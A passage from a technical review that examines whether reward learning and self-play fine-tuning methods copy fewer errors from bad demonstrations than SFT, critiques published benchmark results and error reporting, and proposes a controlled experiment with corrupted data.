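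Their test on a language model used arithmetic questions requiring up to five tool calls, such as "add" or "multiply". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" wherever another tool was needed. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to score these tool calls, then checked whether it scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. It did 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The average was 70.2%, compared with 32.3% for maximum-entropy IRL and 50% for guessing.

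The method had an advantage over the other one because its training data effectively identified the error. Its objective rewards the difference between the demonstrations and a baseline, which the researchers built by replacing every tool name with "unknown", the same placeholder the demonstrators wrote when they did not know a tool. Real annotators who do not know the right tool may choose a plausible wrong one, which such a baseline would not contain. The researchers also tested only the scores and did not use them to train a model to write better tool calls.

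### A consistent error looks like a preference

All these methods need some assumption about how the demonstrators' behaviour relates to what they want. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) explains why this assumption cannot be derived from the behaviour alone. It describes a person by a reward and a "planner" (the process that turns the reward into actions, including any biases), but an observer sees only the actions.

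Suppose annotators consistently praise users' business plans. They may do this because they value praise, because they value honesty but find criticism awkward, or because they have no view and follow a habit. They write the same responses in each case, so an objective that depends only on those responses must treat all three cases alike.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. Their argument assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour perfectly, so more demonstrations would not help. Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either. If a reward and a planner explain the behaviour, the opposite reward combined with a planner that minimises reward explains it equally well and is hardly more complicated. They also argue that explanations in which every action is exactly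 what the person wanted are among the simplest, and simpler than a realistic account of human bias.

IRL methods usually avoid this problem by assuming that people make random errors but choose better options more often. Li and colleagues' policy formula takes the same form, with the reference model added. Methods that make this assumption can treat occasional slips as noise, but they tend to mistake an error that annotators repeat for something the annotators value. Even when a demonstrator learns to choose well over time, their choices may reveal only which option they like best in each situation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds that inferring how much they value the other options requires a further assumption about how they choose.

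*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for a user who repeatedly picks from several options and learns from the results. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes, so it appears to succeed 70% of the time. An unbiased user whose option really succeeds 70% of the time would behave the same way. An observer who sees only the two users' choices can do no better than guess which one is biased, however long they watch.

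An observer who can intervene may learn more. Biechy and colleagues consider making an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user would abandon it, while one with strong confirmation bias would explain the failures away and keep choosing it. The test works for biases that depend on what the user already believes. It fails for some fixed biases. For example, a user who overlooks a constant share of successes still notices every forced failure, just as an unbiased user does. These results concern repeated choices rather than written demonstrations, but a developer with a fixed SFT dataset cannot intervene.

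A developer can bring in outside information instead, for example by checking answers with a calculator or declaring that flattery is a flaw. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a method that detects signs of bias in people's feedback and adjusts the level of rationality assigned to each judgement when training the reward model. The method improved reward learning even when the bias detection was imperfect. The paper also warns of paternalism when a language model overrides what people explicitly chose. If an annotator really wants enthusiastic replies, a detector that treats enthusiasm as bias will remove that preference from the reward.

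## Benchmark results for reward learning and self-play

Reward learning and self-play should copy fewer errors than SFT under some conditions, such as a tight limit on the reward. Most published experiments used good demonstrations, so they don't show whether this happens in practice.

### RFT on the highest-scoring responses

Li and colleagues took the 10,000 demonstrations for RFT from Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with a preferred and a rejected response to each prompt. They selected the demonstrations by using another group's 7-billion-parameter reward model to score the data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from Pythia-1.4b after SFT on all 160,000 preferred responses, they trained one model on the 10,000 demonstrations with SFT and another with RFT.

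RFT outperformed both the starting model and the SFT model on the average reward of its responses to test prompts and on win rate, the share of prompts on which one model's response scores higher than another's. The researchers show these results only in graphs.

The demonstrations were the 6% of the dataset that the reward model scored highest, so this experiment shows how RFT performs on unusually good data. The same reward model also scored the results. If it gives high scores to long apologies, the selected demonstrations will contain many of them, RFT will learn to reward them, and the resulting responses will score well. The experiment therefore shows that RFT can recover a reward model's preferences from the responses it scores highest, but a different judge might not prefer the results.

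### Telling preferred responses from rejected ones

Li and colleagues' main evidence for robustness is the comparison described earlier, in which RFT and IRFT made preferred responses more likely than rejected ones and SFT did not. They suggest that RFT and IRFT are more robust because both methods make the model's own inferior responses less likely.

The comparison uses the probability of the whole response, which shrinks with every extra token. At an average probability of 0.5 per token, a response that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, length may explain part of SFT's result, rather than a failure to favour better responses.

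In a second test, they used IRFT's log-ratio as a reward and measured how often it favoured the better response in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that they had not trained on. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The reward favoured the better response 42.6% of the time with the SFT model, 42.8% with SPIN and 55.6% with IRFT, compared with 50% for random guessing. SPIN also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own responses, but its reward favoured the better response about as often as SFT's, so the contrast alone does not explain IRFT's result.

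Both tests measure whether a model trained on good examples can recognise worse ones. Neither included rejected responses in the training data, so they don't measure how well a model resists bad examples during training.

### IRFT on the Open LLM Leaderboard

For IRFT, Li and colleagues used 50,000 demonstrations from UltraChat200k, which Hugging Face selected for quality from the roughly 1.4 million dialogues in UltraChat. They measured the average score on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard: ARC (school science), MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), GSM8K (math word problems) and TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions).

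Pythia-1.4b scored 37.27 both before training and after SFT. Zephyr-7B, a version of the open model Mistral-7B already trained with SFT on UltraChat200k, started at 59.48. The table compares SPIN with IRFT after the same number of passes through the data. The two IRFT columns differ in how often the model wrote new responses.

| Model | Passes | SPIN | IRFT, new responses 5 times per 2 passes | IRFT, new responses 8 times per 2 passes |
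|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4b | 2 | 37.35 | 37.36 | 37.43 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 4 | 37.18 | 37.69 | 37.57 |
| Zephyr-7B | 2 | 60.32 | 60.71 | 59.85 |
| Zephyr-7B | 4 | 61.02 | 61.03 | 60.25 |

The largest reported gain for Pythia is 0.42 points. The six scores behind the reported average of 37.57 have a mean of 38.02, so either that average or one of the scores is wrong. For Zephyr, IRFT's best result beats SPIN's by 0.01. Li and colleagues write in their appendix that every iteration of their algorithm outperforms every iteration of SPIN, but at both training lengths SPIN beat the version with more frequent generation. They also say in the appendix that they did not expect to beat SPIN by much, because SPIN is a special case of IRFT.

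The table has no SFT result for Zephyr because the researchers expected more SFT to make the model worse. But in their LoRA experiments, more SFT raised Zephyr's average score slightly, from 59.48 to 59.86. SPIN reached 60.13 and IRFT 60.87. TruthfulQA accounts for about 60% of IRFT's lead over SFT.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a run on degraded data. UltraChat contains some weak demonstrations, such as the refusal to review clothes, but Li and colleagues did not separate these from the rest or vary their number, so the scores cannot show how either method handles them.

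### SPIN's original results

Chen and colleagues reported larger gains for SPIN. They also started from Zephyr-7B, whose average on the same six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 60.80 after one round and 63.16 after four. Another pass of ordinary SFT instead lowered the average from 58.14 to 57.23, while DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs labelled by GPT-4 reached 61.31. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversational answers out of ten, SPIN raised the score from 5.94 to 6.78 in three rounds.

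Nearly four of the five points SPIN gained on the leaderboard came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and the GSM8K gain may depend on the starting model. Li and colleagues believe that Chen and colleagues used an early version of Zephyr, released before its training was complete. Li and colleagues tested both versions with the same software, and the early one scored 26.23 on GSM8K while the later one scored 34.19. One round of SPIN raised the GSM8K score by 8.3 points in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but by only 1.7 in Li and colleagues', which used the later version.

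The SFT baseline is just as unstable. Chen and colleagues' extra pass of SFT on UltraChat200k lowered Zephyr's GSM8K score from 26.76 to 25.85. Wang, Sun and colleagues, who developed the SPIN variant T-SPIN, raised Zephyr's score from 25.85 to 42.25 with two passes of SFT on the same dataset. SFT settings can evidently matter more than the choice between SFT and self-play, so a weak SFT baseline could account for much of self-play's apparent advantage.

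### Later comparisons

Several later studies compared SFT, SPIN and their own new method. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues tested Self-Rewarding PPO on Mistral-7B. This method rewards whatever SFT made more likely. They used Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 examples that they chose for its high quality. The average over four benchmarks was 29.96 after SFT, 28.29 after SPIN and 32.43 after Self-Rewarding PPO. SPIN beat SFT only on some individual scores, although they write that it improved on SFT. Training with SFT for six passes instead of two lowered the average to 24.22.

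Self-Rewarding PPO also trained on prompts from UltraFeedback that the SFT and SPIN models never saw, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. About 60% of its lead over SFT came from AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares answers to those of a reference model. Part of that gain may reflect longer answers. Another experiment added 9,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4 to the SFT data. Self-Rewarding PPO then raised Mistral's win rate from 16.2% to 21.2%, but its length-corrected win rate fell from 22.6% to 21.7%.

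Wang, Sun and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on 50,000 UltraChat examples and averaged its scores on ten benchmarks. T-SPIN scored only 39.75 after one round but 42.56 after two, compared with 40.65 for two passes of SFT on the same examples and 42.01 for SFT on all 200,000. Most of the second-round improvement came from IFEval, where T-SPIN's score rose from 7.0 to 27.0. IFEval checks whether a model obeys instructions such as "write in more than 400 words".

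The most recent comparison also has the most repeated runs. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples, with five random seeds per setting. Their method, SPIF, pulls each demonstration's log-ratio reward towards a fixed upper target and each model response's towards a fixed lower one. Once a reward reaches its target, the loss stops pushing it further.

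The table shows the average score in each comparison. The SPIF rows show averages over the study's four benchmarks after three rounds, and the T-SPIN row shows results after two. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| New method | Model | SFT | SPIN | New method's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding PPO | Mistral-7B | 29.96 | 28.29 | 32.43 |
| T-SPIN | Zephyr-7B | 40.65 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
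| SPIF | Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| SPIF | Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| SPIF | Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |

SPIN never beats SFT by more than 0.2 points here and does clearly worse in two rows. The new method wins every comparison, but its developers ran each one and had more reason to tune it than to tune the baselines.

SPIF is the most relevant of these methods to bad demonstrations. Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that a demonstration may be no better than the model's own response, or worse in some respects, and that SPIN's reward can then overfit to a misleading comparison. A bounded reward should limit the damage, as the limit R did in the earlier three-response example. But SPIF measures its log-ratio relative to the latest model, so the total allowed change grows over the rounds.

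The paper's evidence that SPIF's reward is more robust is about training stability. SPIF's rewards stayed much smaller than SPIN's, and the size of its gradients stayed between about 10 and 100, whereas SPIN's fell from around 10,000 to around 0.0001. These measurements suggest smoother training, but the main experiments do not compare results on good and bad demonstrations.

#### What happens to the demonstrations themselves

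Wang, Chen and colleagues studied SPACE, another variant of SPIN, and found that SPIN lowered the reward of the demonstrations during its first round, meaning that the demonstrations became less likely than before training. The reward gap between the demonstrations and the model's own responses still widened, because the model's responses lost probability faster. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that from the second round on, the demonstrations were less likely than the model's own responses.

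This could accidentally protect a model from bad demonstrations. But SPIN also lowers the probability of good demonstrations, and the lost probability goes to responses that neither the demonstrators nor the earlier model wrote. The loss does not control the quality of those responses.

### What the benchmarks can detect

Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks reveal little about most of the flaws that bad demonstrations can teach. A model could learn to praise every business plan without scoring any lower on HellaSwag, which tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. On five of the six leaderboard benchmarks, the software computes the probability of each option and records whether the correct one is highest, so the model never writes an answer. These tests would therefore miss flattery, invented sources and insecure code.

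TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring alignment, since a model trained on confident falsehoods might do worse on it. But a higher score after training on UltraChat does not show resistance to false demonstrations, because the demonstrations may just teach caution, as in the Southampton example. GSM8K and IFEval require written answers, but a low score on either can reflect a problem with format. In Wang, Sun and colleagues' tests, Zephyr scored only 2.8 on IFEval even though it had already been through SFT for conversation, while the Mistral model it was built from scored 23.6.

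AlpacaEval and MT-Bench score whole responses, so they could detect some bad behaviour. But their questions are general, so they could miss a flaw that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples, as happened with models trained on diluted insecure code.

### Missing error bars

Most of the differences are small enough to need error bars, but most of the tables have none. Li and colleagues say in their paper's checklist that they include the variance for all plots, but their tables of benchmark scores give only single numbers. Li, Zhang and colleagues averaged over five seeds but did not report the spread in their main table.

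The limited number of test questions adds uncertainty even when training is perfectly repeatable. GSM8K has about 1,300 questions, so a score near 35% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The six-benchmark average in Li and colleagues' tables has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this uncertainty, but a gain of 0.42 points for Pythia is still weak evidence of improvement, and a lead of 0.01 points over SPIN is no evidence of an advantage.

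Training adds further variation. The SPACE and T-SPIN papers, which share several authors, both tested SPIN on Mistral-7B with 50,000 UltraChat examples. The starting model scores 37.68 on GSM8K in both. After two rounds of SPIN, the score falls to 32.85 in one paper and rises to 39.67 in the other. The two runs may have used different samples or settings, but the results suggest opposite conclusions about whether SPIN damages mathematical ability.

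Li and colleagues' average of 61.03 also can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' 63.16, because the two averages use different versions of ARC. Zephyr scores 74.8 on the version Li and colleagues used and 58.0 on the harder version Chen and colleagues used.

### The cost of the extra training

Self-play also uses more computation than SFT. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds in about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Generating responses took 1.45 hours per round, and training took 4.3 hours in the first round and 8.6 hours in each later one. SPACE took about four hours per round on eight faster H100 GPUs. Generating seven responses per prompt instead of one increased this to more than 18 hours. It also raised the average score after one round from 50.18 to 51.06, but by the third round the version with one response scored slightly higher.

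Extra training on the same pairs does not explain all of the gains. In both studies, more passes through the first round's responses brought less improvement than generating new ones. But SFT did not get the same amount of computation in either comparison. A developer could use 36 hours of GPU time to try several SFT settings, or to have a judge model check the demonstrations. The second option is more relevant for someone worried about bad data.

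### A direct test

A direct test would corrupt a known share of the demonstrations, train the same starting model with each method, and measure how quickly each method's results worsen as that share increases. Ghiasvand and colleagues did this for fixed-choice labels by testing REALM on simulated annotators with chosen error rates. The same design would work for written responses.

Anthropic-HH is an easy dataset to start with because each prompt already has a rejected response. Researchers could replace 0%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the preferred responses with rejected ones. The rejected responses are often only slightly worse and share no single flaw, so a second dataset should contain errors whose cause is known. The health questions that Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues paired with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers would be suitable. The wrong answers should vary with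 no pattern in one condition and follow a rule in another, such as always recommending double the correct dose. Researchers should also compare rule-following errors on one kind of prompt with the same number of errors spread across all prompts.

Benchmarks should mainly measure how much worse each method gets as the share of bad data rises. Suppose SFT gives good answers 80% of the time after training on clean data and 60% when a fifth of the data is bad, while SPIN falls from 84% to 64%. SPIN is better at both levels, but it is no more robust because both methods drop by 20 points. Its lead over SFT would have to grow with the share of bad data to support a claim of robustness.

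A method can also look robust because it hardly changes the model. The test therefore needs to measure both what each method learns from the good demonstrations and what flaws it picks up from the bad ones. One control should be SFT stopped at the same KL divergence from the starting model as RFT or SPIN. If that control does equally well, a developer could get the same protection with less computation by stopping SFT early. Another control should be SFT on filtered data with the same total computing time.

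Any protection a limited reward provides depends on the starting model, so the experiment should include both a pretrained model and one already trained with SFT on the corrupted data. Researchers should also choose learning rates and stopping points without a clean validation set, unless every method gets the same one. Otherwise, a method's apparent robustness could come from the clean examples.

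Researchers should sample each model's responses at temperatures 0 and 1, on prompts like the corrupted ones and on unrelated prompts. People or a judge model not involved in selecting the data should then check the responses for the known flaw. For RFT, researchers can also test directly whether the reward model scores a correct answer above the wrong answer used as a demonstration. This would show whether a failure began with the reward or with the policy training. Researchers should run each setting with at least five seeds and report the spread.

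If a reward model learns simple rules more easily than complicated ones, the theory predicts that RFT will lose less than the matched SFT control when errors are scattered, and about as much when they follow a rule. IRFT and SPIN should show little advantage over the control in either case unless training stops well short of their optimum. If all three methods outperformed the control on errors that follow a rule, that would be the strongest evidence for Li and colleagues' claim, and the equivalence between reward learning and SFT would not explain the result.
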